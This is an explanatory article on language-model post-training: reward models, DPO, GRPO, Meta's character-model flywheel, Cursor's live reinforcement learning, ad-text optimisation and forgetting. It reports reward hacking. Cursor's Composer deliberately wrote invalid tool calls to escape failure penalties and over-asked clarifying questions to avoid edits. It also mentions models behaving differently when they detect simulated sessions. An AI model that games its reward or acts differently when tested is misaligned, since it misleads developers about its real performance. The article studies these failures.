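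The loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding five points to every response to one prompt does not change the loss, so scores on different prompts are not comparable. This caused a problem when Meta looked for difficult prompts by picking those with the lowest average scores. Long conversations scored lower regardless of difficulty, and the selection contained four times too many role-play and romantic prompts. The team switched to picking prompts where the scores of the model's responses varied widely.

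Reward models also go out of date quickly. On comparisons from logged conversations, Meta's September 2024 reward model predicted 72.5% of choices correctly for September but only 57.5% for December. On comparisons from live chats, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 51.3%, barely above chance. The December model, trained on all the data up to then, scored 74.2% on the logged comparisons from both months. Nie and colleagues say the old and new data could be combined this way because the annotators' guidelines stayed nearly constant, so the labels did not contradict each other.

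### Keeping the best of several responses

The simplest way to use a reward model is *rejection sampling*. A model generates several responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the best one if its score clears a threshold. For example, if four responses score 0.2, 1.1, 1.9 and 0.7, a threshold of 1.5 makes the third an example for supervised fine-tuning, while a threshold of 2 excludes all four.

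Meta rebuilds this set from recent traffic for every version. Some of the candidate responses come from versions with 405 billion weights, which Meta trains but does not deploy because the 70-billion versions are more efficient to run. Training on these responses is a form of *distillation*, in which one model learns from another's outputs. The fine-tuning mix also includes safety examples, demonstrations of tools such as image generation, fixes for particular failures, and Llama 3.1's original post-training data, which helps preserve general skills.

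### The penalised objective

Fine-tuning on the best responses shows a model only what to imitate. Direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning also use the worse responses, and both start from InstructGPT's objective, written here as an average over the policy's responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is the penalty for drift, and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the model from an earlier stage. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses that the policy writes. The best possible policy has an exact formula:

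$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Imagine a prompt with two possible responses. The reference model gives a plain one 90% of the time and a lively one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores the lively one a point higher.

| Penalty $\beta$ | Share of lively responses under the best policy |
|---|---|
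| 10 (strong) | 10.9% |
| 1 | 23.2% |
| 0.1 (weak) | 99.96% |

A strong penalty leaves the model almost unchanged, while a weak one lets training push it nearly all the way toward the outputs the reward model scores highest, even when those scores are mistaken.

Developers can also adjust $\beta$ during training. According to Lambert, the first work to apply reinforcement learning from human preferences to language models, in 2019, set a target for the divergence and adjusted $\beta$ to stay near it. $\beta$ rose by up to 2% per step when the divergence was above the target and fell when it was below. Most later recipes that kept a penalty used a small fixed $\beta$.

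### Direct preference optimization

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), the method that Jin and colleagues used, follows from the formula for the best policy. Rearranging that formula gives the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry loss cancels $Z(x)$, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt. The result is the formula that Jin and colleagues maximise, but without the persona and with a minus sign, because training minimises a loss.

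Before training, the policy and the reference model are the same, so the two rewards are equal and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the probability of the preferred response and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.63. The developer needs only a file of comparisons and can train on it much as in supervised fine-tuning.

The responses in that file often come from older models, so they may not show what the current policy gets wrong. Meta accepts this limitation and uses DPO to make small fixes for urgent safety and style problems. For example, characters answered Hindi speakers in English. The team built fine-tuning and DPO examples from failures in live traffic, and collected extra comparisons because the reward model scored English responses to Hindi prompts above Hindi ones. On a deliberately hard test set, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%.

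### Reinforcement learning

In the last stage, the policy writes new responses while it trains. Meta uses a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes a group of responses to each prompt and training compares each reward $R_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Rewards of 1, 1, 3 and 3 give values of −1, −1, 1 and 1. Training makes the last two responses more likely and the first two less likely, with a cap on how much a token's probability can usefully change in one update. If all four rewards are equal, the model learns nothing from the prompt, which is another reason to choose prompts with varied scores. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a model that wrote only malformed search queries. Every attempt failed in the same way, so reinforcement learning had nothing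 to reward until fine-tuning on a few hundred well-formed examples produced some successes.

Meta keeps the penalty for drifting from a reference model, but its reference is a moving average of the starting checkpoint and later ones. This average follows the model being trained with a lag, so the model can change more than it could with a fixed reference.

The policy's style depends on the prompts as well as the reward model's score. Each prompt is a real conversation with its last response missing, and the policy tends to copy the style of the earlier turns. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the reward model's input so that it could not reward them, but the average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Meta now removes such patterns from the conversations it trains on.

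### Results from live users

Meta runs a seven-day A/B test on each candidate, typically with 10% of traffic on the new version and 10% on the current one. It reports two measures. *Engagement breadth* is the share of days a user was active, averaged over everyone in the group. *Engagement depth* is the total activity per user, such as messages sent, averaged only over people who were active. The table gives the change in each for the eight versions released after launch, with approximate 95% margins of error. The last two columns show how often the reward model rated the new version's response higher than the old one's, on conversations from users and on internal conversations with staff and contractors.

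| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% (±1.3) | +3.5% (±4.4) | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% (±1.0) | +1.4% (±4.5) | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% (±1.2) | +3.8% (±3.5) | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% (±1.0) | +18.2% (±2.5) | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% (±0.4) | −2.9% (±2.7) | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% (±0.6) | +19.4% (±2.3) | 58.8% | 57.3% |
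| 14 | +8.8% (±2.4) | +11.2% (±3.9) | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% (±0.5) | +5.0% (±1.0) | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Both measures rose in six of the eight versions. Nie and colleagues report gains in both for seven, but although each measure rose seven times, the exceptions were different versions. In four versions (10, 11, 13 and 14), both gains were clearly larger than chance would explain.

Some of these gains came from images rather than better training. Version 9 introduced images on request. Compared with a text-only version, images raised breadth by 1.7%, which is as large as version 9's whole gain. Version 10 began sending images unprompted, which the team calls the main driver of engagement in that release.

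Two narrower experiments isolate the effects of training choices, because both arms of each started from the same checkpoint. Reinforcement learning on prompts from the latest version's traffic, instead of older versions', raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%. Using GRPO instead of a form of DPO that generates new responses during training raised breadth by 1.5%. The first result is the study's best evidence that fresh conversations are worth collecting for every version.

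### Why version 12 failed

On user traffic, the reward model scored version 12 as the biggest improvement of any version, with a win rate of 70.7%. On internal traffic its win rate was only 43.7%, meaning that the reward model usually scored version 11 higher. Users were active on about as many days as before, but depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had pushed the policy towards unusual responses that the reward model could not score reliably. This is an example of over-optimization, which a later section examines.

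Meta then adopted two limits. It aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as dangerous, and it investigates whenever the user and internal win rates diverge sharply. Only the second limit fits the results well. Versions 11 and 14 both exceeded 65% on user traffic and did very well, and version 14 had the largest gain in breadth. The paper's text lists version 14 among the versions that kept to the new limits, even though it exceeded 65%. The gap between the two win rates distinguishes version 12 much more clearly, at 27 points compared with 11 for version 14, the next largest. But because the second limit is based on one failure, it may not catch the next one.

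### Four biases in user signals

Meta also trained models to predict whether, after a response, a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, leave a heart, give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write feedback. In a small study, the predictions for continuing and for thumbs-up largely agreed with the main reward model, but the team did not use them directly in reinforcement learning because it had found four biases.

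- Users rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, and wait for the final answer. A model trained on thumbs would learn to write a long answer immediately instead of asking.
- Many thumbs-up arrive as people say goodnight, when thanks and flattery are common. Han and colleagues found the same bias in hearts, and their model learned to say goodbye too often.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation. A predictor can do well by recognising the activity without judging the response.
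- A user who was already happy is more likely to react well to the next message, so the predictor gives the latest response credit for earlier ones.

Meta uses its predictions of whether a user will continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up only to help rank candidate responses in rejection sampling. This is safer than using them in reinforcement learning because they can only influence the choice among responses a model has already written. Reinforcement learning would keep changing the policy to raise the predicted reaction, and would eventually find responses that exploit biases in the predictions.

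### What engagement measures leave out

Random assignment makes the A/B tests good evidence that some versions caused people to return more often or write more during one week. But they are weak evidence that people benefited, because people send more messages both when they enjoy a conversation and when they have to repeat a request the character misunderstood.

Depth can rise even when no user sends more messages. Suppose one user sends ten messages a week and another sends two, for an average of six. If the new version drives the second user away, only the first is counted and depth rises to ten, a gain of 67%. Breadth would fall, which is why depth means little on its own.

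Nie and colleagues describe the product as centred on entertainment, social connection and well-being, but their tests do not measure whether users felt better, felt less lonely or were glad of the time they spent. Annotators also chose the more engaging response, so their judgments are not an independent check on whether users benefited. A seven-day test is too short to show whether people later tire of a character or come to depend on it.

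Some other results measure something closer to what users would want. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of responses that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, as measured by a grader model. The model lost some general ability, at least at first. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a hard mathematics benchmark, compared with 68.0% for Meta's standard assistant of the same size.

### Earlier rounds at Anthropic and Meta

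Anthropic was already repeating these stages in 2022 because a reward model's scores become less reliable as the policy improves. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of RLHF, describes this weakness. A reward model learns from the responses of an early policy, most of which deserve low scores, so its training data contains few responses as good as those the improved policy produces.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes Anthropic's solution. Roughly every week, the company collected new comparisons of its best models' responses, retrained its preference model (its name for a reward model) and trained a new policy rather than simply continuing to train the old one. It also gave crowdworkers several checkpoints at once, so that the comparisons would not all come from one model. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting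 models to those trained on a fixed set of comparisons. The drawback was having to pay people for new judgments in every round.

Meta used repeated rounds for its general models too. The chat version of Llama 2 (2023) went through five rounds. The first four used rejection sampling, and Meta added reinforcement learning only in the fifth. Llama 3 (2024) went through six rounds, each with new preference data, rejection sampling, fine-tuning and DPO. CharacterFlywheel extended this routine to use conversations and A/B tests from a live product.

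### What recent recipes do differently

Developers now use reinforcement learning on checkable tasks for much of what they used to do with preference training. The *RLHF Book* describes one recipe from before this shift and one from after it. The earlier recipe, for Tülu 3 in late 2024, used about a million fine-tuning examples and a million preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning on only about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. For the later one, the Chinese company DeepSeek started training its reasoning model R1 by fine-tuning on just over 100,000 examples, then used large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. It then used rejection sampling to collect about 800,000 examples for another round of fine-tuning, and finished with reinforcement learning on both checkable tasks and general preferences.

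Some developers now skip preference training. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a program could check every prompt in the training set, so the team did not need a reward model whose errors might outweigh the useful signal. *Rufus-Air* (2026) keeps the preference stage without paying for new labels. Its developers took prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic released in 2022, scored the policy's responses with a publicly available reward model, and subtracted points for length.

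*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the conventional reward model with the policy itself. For tasks without a simple check, the policy reasons about a response and grades it against a rubric, and reinforcement learning trains it both to write and to grade. DeepSeek reports robust scores from few human annotations. But a policy that grades its own work may overlook the errors it makes, and experiments by Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest this risk is real.

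The developers of GLM-5, another Chinese model, combine several kinds of score. According to *GLM-5* (2026), rules are precise but cover few cases, trained reward models give steady scores but are easier to exploit, and models that write out their evaluations are harder to exploit but less consistent. The team also trains on responses by expert human writers, because optimising only on model-written text tends to make the style wordy and formulaic.

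Many of these recipes no longer include a penalty for moving away from a reference model. GLM-5's developers removed it from their reasoning stage to speed up improvement, and Moonshot trained its recent Kimi models without it. Lambert argues that checkable rewards are much harder to exploit than reward models, so the policy needs less restraint. When his team trained a model to work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made breakdowns in training less severe but lowered the reward, and the team left it out.

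The software that generates a model's responses and the software that trains on them can assign different probabilities to the same token. The errors build up over many steps, so developers of models that carry out long tasks now worry more about this mismatch. In GLM-5's reasoning stage, training ignores any token for which the two probabilities differ by more than a factor of two.

Another change is to train specialists separately and combine them afterwards. DeepSeek trained more than ten, for areas such as mathematics and coding, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It then trained a single student model $\pi_\theta$ to minimise

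$$\sum_i w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

where $\pi_{E_i}$ is a specialist and $w_i$ its weight. The student writes a response, the relevant specialist calculates how likely it would have made each possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities closer to the specialist's. This is *on-policy distillation*, since the student learns from its own responses. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model built from twelve specialists, explains the advantage. A student that only imitates finished answers never learns what to do after its own mistakes.

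The evidence for training separate specialists is mixed. *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) says that training one model on many domains at once makes them interfere with each other, but GLM-5's developers mixed mathematics, science, coding and tool use in one stage and saw steady gains in all four. They use on-policy distillation for a different purpose, as a final stage that restores skills lost during earlier ones. On-policy distillation also requires a lot of computation when a single task takes hundreds of steps, because the student has to attempt every task itself. *Replay, Don't Resample* therefore trains the student on the specialists' recorded attempts, which saves computation but means the data is no longer on-policy.

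## Training directly on live use

Meta updates its characters using annotators, reward models and week-long tests. *Training on live use* removes most of these steps. The deployed model responds to real requests, users' reactions supply the reward, and the developer releases the adjusted weights within hours. The developer then trains the next version on users' reactions to this one.

Staged training also starts from real requests, but it stores them and trains the policy on them after the users have left. A reward model therefore has to estimate how those users would have reacted to the policy's new responses.

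A simulated environment has no user. For Composer 2, Cursor simulated coding sessions, each with a codebase, an isolated computer to run code on and the same tools as the real product. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the model tries each problem several times and is rewarded for code that is correct, concise and well engineered. Programmers at work won't wait for several attempts at the same edit, so live training usually gets one attempt per request.

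Simulation also has a weakness, because the person using a computer is much harder to imitate than the computer itself. Models can also sometimes tell that a session is fake and behave differently in it, as Cursor researcher Federico Cassano explains in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

### Cursor's autocomplete

The first model Cursor trained on live use was Tab, its autocomplete model. Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Tab predicts the next edit and may show it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. Often even a perfect model could not predict what the programmer is about to do, and in those cases Tab should show nothing, because wrong suggestions are distracting.

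One solution is a separate filter that hides some suggestions. In 2022, a programmer who examined GitHub Copilot, a rival product, found that it calculated a score from 11 facts, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the last suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead wanted Tab itself to learn when not to make a suggestion.

Suppose an accepted suggestion earns $G$, a rejected one costs $L$, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing the suggestion earns $Gp - L(1-p)$ on average, which is positive when $p > L/(G+L)$. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give the example of a model that should make a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance is at least 25%. A reward of 0.75 for acceptance and −0.25 for rejection achieves this, because the average reward becomes

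$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

With rewards of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion and −0.25 for a rejected one, a hundred suggestions with a 40% chance of acceptance would on average gain 30 points and lose 15, for a net of +0.15 per suggestion. At 10%, they would gain 7.5 points and lose 22.5, for a net of −0.15 per suggestion. At 25%, the gains and losses cancel, so showing a suggestion is worth the same as showing nothing. The break-even point depends only on the ratio between the two rewards, so it would be the same with rewards of 3 and −1.

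Cursor's real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether Tab can jump to another place in the code and suggest more there. Under the simple version, a closing bracket would earn as much as a whole function. GitHub had a similar problem with Copilot, which it originally optimised for the highest possible acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, so the company also began optimising for the number of characters that users accepted and kept.

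### The policy gradient

The reward has to become a change in the weights. Write $s$ for the state of the code, $a$ for what Tab does (show a particular suggestion, or nothing), $R(s,a)$ for the reward and $J(\theta)$ for the average reward of a policy with weights $\theta$. The *policy gradient* is the direction in which to move the weights to raise $J$ fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

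The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the direction of change in the weights that makes action $a$ more likely. Training multiplies it by the reward and averages over many samples. Each accepted suggestion therefore moves the weights to make that suggestion more likely, with a strength of 0.75, and each rejected one moves them to make it less likely, with a strength of 0.25. Showing nothing has a reward of zero, so it doesn't change the weights directly. It becomes more common where rejections have made suggestions less likely, because the probabilities must add up to one.

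The formula averages over actions drawn from the current policy, so the method needs on-policy data. If Tab shows a certain suggestion half the time and an update reduces this to a fifth of the time, the records from before the update contain that suggestion two and a half times as often as the updated model shows it. A developer can reweight the old records to correct the proportions, but they contain no reactions to suggestions that users had not yet seen.

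Cursor therefore has to release the new checkpoint and see how people react to it before taking the next reliable step. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. If requests arrived evenly through the day, Cursor would receive 25 to 33 million per step. Simulated training doesn't require this wait. While training Composer 2, Cursor could even update the weights partway through a response, so that the later tokens came from a newer policy.

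Cursor released the resulting Tab model in September 2025. It makes 21% fewer suggestions than the previous model, and its acceptance rate is 28% higher. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), while the number of rejected suggestions fell. For example, if the old acceptance rate was 25%, 100 suggestions would have led to 25 acceptances and 75 rejections. In the same situations, the new model would make 79 suggestions, with 25 acceptances and 54 rejections. This matches the aim of the reward, which was to teach Tab when to show nothing, but it is not evidence that Tab became better at predicting code.

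### Composer's five-hour loop

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. The loop follows the six-step cycle described earlier, with rewards based on users' actions in the editor. Before each release, Cursor runs tests that include one built from its own engineers' coding sessions. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data come from the checkpoint being trained. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would make training harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

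In an A/B test of the method on Composer 1.5, Cursor's measure of how often edits stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses arrived 10.3% faster. Staying in the codebase is a stricter standard than acceptance, which Tab's reward relies on, because programmers often accept code and delete it later. But Cursor published no sample sizes or margins of error, and it is unclear how many checkpoints the improvement took.

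Live training also adds to a model that has learned most of its skills elsewhere. Composer 2 went through further training on code and then large-scale reinforcement learning in simulated sessions. Cursor attributes the improvements in Composer 2.5 to more training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods.

### Two reward hacks

Composer uses tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which the model had written an invalid tool call, so the model could avoid a bad score by writing one. With made-up scores of +1 for success and −1 for failure, attempting a task with a 20% chance of success earns −0.6 on average, while an invalid call brings no penalty. Composer began to write invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail.

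The policy gradient can explain how training encouraged broken calls without ever scoring them. Each recorded failure made genuine attempts at similar tasks less likely, and some of the lost probability went to broken calls, which carried no penalty. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the examples with broken calls and counting them as failures.

In the other hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of the reward came from the edits it made, so it couldn't be penalised for code it didn't write. Cursor wants the model to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, however rarely the model edited. Without a fix, the editing rate would have fallen steeply. Staff noticed the decline in their monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate, but they haven't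 published the new formula.

In both hacks, Composer exploited an option that earned zero reward. Tab also has a zero-reward option, but it is intentional, since Cursor wants Tab to show nothing when a suggestion would probably fail. A broken tool call, however, is no use to someone who asked Composer for working code. Neither Cursor's reward nor Meta's measured whether a question was needed. Composer asked more questions in the second hack, while Meta's models trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions.

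Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with when training on real users than in a simulation. A later section examines this claim.

### Advertising clicks as a reward

A model can be rewarded for real-world results without being trained live. Meta's AdLlama, a model with 7 billion weights, suggests variations on a business's ad text, and the business chooses which to run. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) based the reward on the *click-through rate*, the share of views that lead to a click.

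Advertisers had long tested several human-written texts with the same image and target audience, so differences in clicks could be attributed to the text. Meta made about 7 million pairs of texts from these tests, using only texts with at least 2,000 views, and trained a reward model to predict which text in each pair would get the higher click rate. The model was right on about 57% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

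Chance alone limits how accurate such a model can be. If two texts have true click-through rates of 3.1% and 3.3% and each gets 2,000 views, the worse one will get more clicks over a third of the time. Reinforcement learning then reliably raised the reward model's scores, but the text eventually became repetitive or irrelevant. The team used a small number of human judgments and a second reward model, trained on different data, to choose an earlier checkpoint.

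Meta compared AdLlama with a model fine-tuned to imitate good advertisements in an A/B test with 34,849 US advertisers. The test tracked their new advertisements for ten weeks from February 16, 2024. AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3% (p = 0.03). The 95% confidence interval for the increase, calculated from the reported standard error, runs from under 1% to about 13%, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

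Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, while the number of advertisements stayed about the same. Jiang and colleagues took this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions more. But Meta's delivery system favours the variations that perform best, so some of the extra clicks may have come from having more variations to choose from. Clicks were also a stand-in for purchases, which were too rare to give a usable signal.

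AdLlama learned from past advertisements in a single round, so its training was staged by the definition above. In a live version, clicks on AdLlama's own texts would train the next checkpoint. Even then, the feedback would come from Facebook users who see the advertisement, not from the business that requested the text. The reward did not measure whether a business would want to run the text.

### Slow, noisy and scarce feedback

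Users currently react within about an hour of Composer suggesting an edit. As models take on longer tasks, users will return less often. If a task runs overnight, Cursor may have replaced the checkpoint once or twice before anyone looks at the result, and the reaction will no longer be on-policy. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on long tasks to be less frequent but clearer, because the user judges a finished piece of work. But a single judgment then has to cover hundreds of actions. In simulated training, Cursor applies the final reward for a long task to everything the model wrote, so pointless steps in a successful attempt are rewarded too.

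Short tasks give noisy feedback. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's autocomplete loop. The imitation counts a suggestion as rejected if the user does not press Tab within ten seconds, even if the user is still reading it.

Large numbers of reactions reduce random noise. Measuring an acceptance rate of around 50% to within one percentage point takes about 9,600 independent reactions, and to within a tenth of a point about 960,000. Tab handles 960,000 requests in under four minutes, though it shows a suggestion for only some of them. A company with 500 programmers who each reacted to 20 responses a day would need 96 days to collect 960,000 reactions. It would probably need longer to reach the same precision, because reactions from the same few people to the same code are not independent. This is a serious obstacle to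 training a separate Composer for each organisation, which Cursor is considering.

Kongsilp's simulations tested an extreme case of this, with one user per model and 30 tasks a day. A judge chose which attempts to train on. In preliminary tests, one version of the judge misclassified only 2.9% of negative reactions as approval, or 8.1% on a type of task left out of its training. But it still classified users who politely gave up as satisfied, and three of the five models that relied on it collapsed after the first night.

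A stricter version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five models stayed close to those trained on true outcomes. But it approved few attempts, and by day 60 its models had fallen to the level of models that judged their own work. There were so few user reactions that strict filtering left too little training data, while loose filtering let in errors. These were very small models fine-tuned on accepted attempts, so the results don't show that Cursor's method would fail in the same way.

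Even a clear reaction may apply only to one situation. If a user tells a coding model to stop adding comments, they might mean in one file, in one project or in everything they write. Training shared weights on that instruction could change the model for everyone. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) treats this as a problem of scope and points out that some messages give no reliable basis for a lasting change.

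### How common is live training?

Cursor called its approach unusual in 2025. According to Jackson and colleagues, most other providers trained on fixed datasets or paid judgments and released a named model every few months. Cursor has an interest in looking different, but researchers elsewhere describe much the same situation. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) states that models gain nothing from their interactions once deployed. It says this is hard to change in practice, partly because training servers usually cannot reach users' computers and real interactions rarely produce a numerical score. *Position* (2026) argues that developers who largely ignore the rewards available after deployment give up performance indefinitely.

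Autocomplete is the easiest case for live training because users respond to every suggestion within seconds, but not all autocomplete models are trained this way. GitHub, for example, improved Copilot's next-edit suggestions through reinforcement learning on a large collection of code, with a custom grader scoring the suggestions.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of Grok, is the closest other candidate. In August 2025 it quietly released a coding model, grok-code-fast-1, under the codename "sonic". xAI reported that its team had followed discussions among users and deployed several new checkpoints during this trial to address their feedback. It promised further improvements "in days rather than weeks". This is documented evidence of frequent updates prompted by users, but staff who read complaints and decide what to fix are not the same as a loop in which users' reactions are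 the reward.

Public information about later Grok models also points to staged training. In March 2026, LatestLY covered an update to the test version of Grok 4.20 that improved instruction-following and reduced false claims about what the model could do. Any kind of post-training might produce these changes. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on "human and synthetic reward signals". Some of the safety training data came from real use, but the card describes no continuous training loop and reports most test results for a "final deployed checkpoint". In November 2026, Musk announced that Grok 4.8 had moved from initial training to reinforcement learning, with a limited release to follow, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout*.

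xAI may do more than it has described. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores AI developers on what they disclose, gives the company zero for information on which of its products' usage data go into training. The claim that Grok learns continuously from its users is therefore unproven. For Cursor's two models, by contrast, the company has published the reward signals, the turnaround times and some of the failures.

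## What a new version forgets and what it inherits

*Forgetting* is the loss of abilities or safeguards when a model learns something new. It happens because the same weights help the model write code, answer history questions and refuse dangerous requests, so training for one of these tasks changes weights that the others use.

A single training step shows the mechanism. The step moves the weights by $-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{new}}$, where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new task and $\eta$ is the *learning rate*, which sets the size of the step. The loss on an old task then changes by roughly

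$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\;\nabla L_{\text{old}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{new}}$$

If both tasks benefit from moving the weights in similar directions, the product is positive and performance on the old task improves too. If they need opposite movements, performance on the old task gets worse. The damage from one step is tiny, but a training run takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and $L_{\text{new}}$ has no term for the old task that would correct it.

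Developers measure forgetting by running the same tests before and after training. The scores in this table are invented.

| Test (invented scores) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools (the new task) | 50 | 70 | +20 |
| General knowledge | 65 | 65 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 60 | 59 | −1 |
| Following instructions | 80 | 72 | −8 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 96 | 81 | −15 |

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) calls the improvement on the new task the *gain* and the average loss on the other tasks the *drop*. Here the gain is 20 points and the drop is 6. Even with a drop of only 6 points, this model now complies with 19% of harmful requests, up from 4%.

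### Does reinforcement learning cause less forgetting?

In 2025, two research groups found that how much a model forgets depends on the training method. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) taught a Qwen model with 3 billion weights mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They tried dozens of settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between learning the new skill and keeping old ones. With reinforcement learning, scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly moved as the new skill improved. With supervised fine-tuning, those scores fell, most sharply when the new skill was mathematics, where even small gains came with large drops.

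Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to how far training moves a model's responses on the new task from its earlier ones. The larger the shift, the more the model forgets elsewhere, whichever training method is used. They measured the shift with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among their language models.

A model might solve a problem correctly by method A 60% of the time and by method B 20% of the time, and get it wrong the other 20%. The smallest change that makes it always right keeps A and B in proportion, at 75% and 25%. Reinforcement learning tends to end near such a solution because it works with responses the model already gives. Demonstrations by someone who always uses B pull the model towards 100% B, which is a much larger change for the same accuracy. In a toy experiment with handwritten digits, researchers calculated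 which correct labels were closest to what the model already tended to output. Fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

Chen and colleagues tested four Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights and found that removing the penalty for drifting from the original model usually made little difference to forgetting. Forgetting depended instead on whether the training data was on-policy, meaning written by the model as it currently stood. Fine-tuning on responses the model had written before training started still caused substantial forgetting, but having it write new ones at the start of each pass through the data greatly reduced forgetting. This takes much less compute than generating new responses at every step.

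*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) attributes the forgetting to training settings instead. Researchers often choose the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples per step) that give the best score on the new task. In one tool-use experiment, gentler settings lowered that score by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points more of the model's earlier abilities. In the case where Chen and colleagues had seen fine-tuning cause the most forgetting, Joshi and colleagues found fine-tuning settings that matched reinforcement learning's gain with essentially no loss of earlier abilities.

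Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, but found that the model never caught up on the new task. The results may differ because Joshi and colleagues also used smaller batches, which give the model more training steps per pass through the data. Their criticism applies less easily to *RL's Razor*, which compared the best results from many settings. Joshi and colleagues also mainly compared ordinary fine-tuning with self-distillation, another on-policy method, rather than with reinforcement learning. Self-distillation worked across a wider range of settings than ordinary fine-tuning, but it too caused severe forgetting when they chose settings based only on the new task. On-policy data therefore seems helpful but not necessary for avoiding forgetting.

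Forgetting also depends on where the demonstrations come from. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), demonstrations written by a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model, as the distance explanation predicts.

Models also forget during reinforcement learning itself, even when the set of prompts never changes. Once every response to a prompt is correct, the equal rewards teach nothing, so the prompt stops influencing training while other prompts keep moving the weights. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, saved the successful responses from such runs and fine-tuned fresh copies of the models on them, either in their original order or shuffled. For each problem they recorded the best success rate the model ever reached and how much of it the model later lost. These are the averages, in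 percentage points, for a 3-billion-weight Llama model on coding problems:

| Order of the responses | Best gain reached | Later lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.8 | 12.4 | 29.4 |
| Shuffled | 37.5 | 4.3 | 33.2 |

The net gain of 29.4 points does not show the 12.4 points lost along the way. The original order caused more loss in all six combinations of model and subject and a lower final score in four of them.

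### Remedies and their costs

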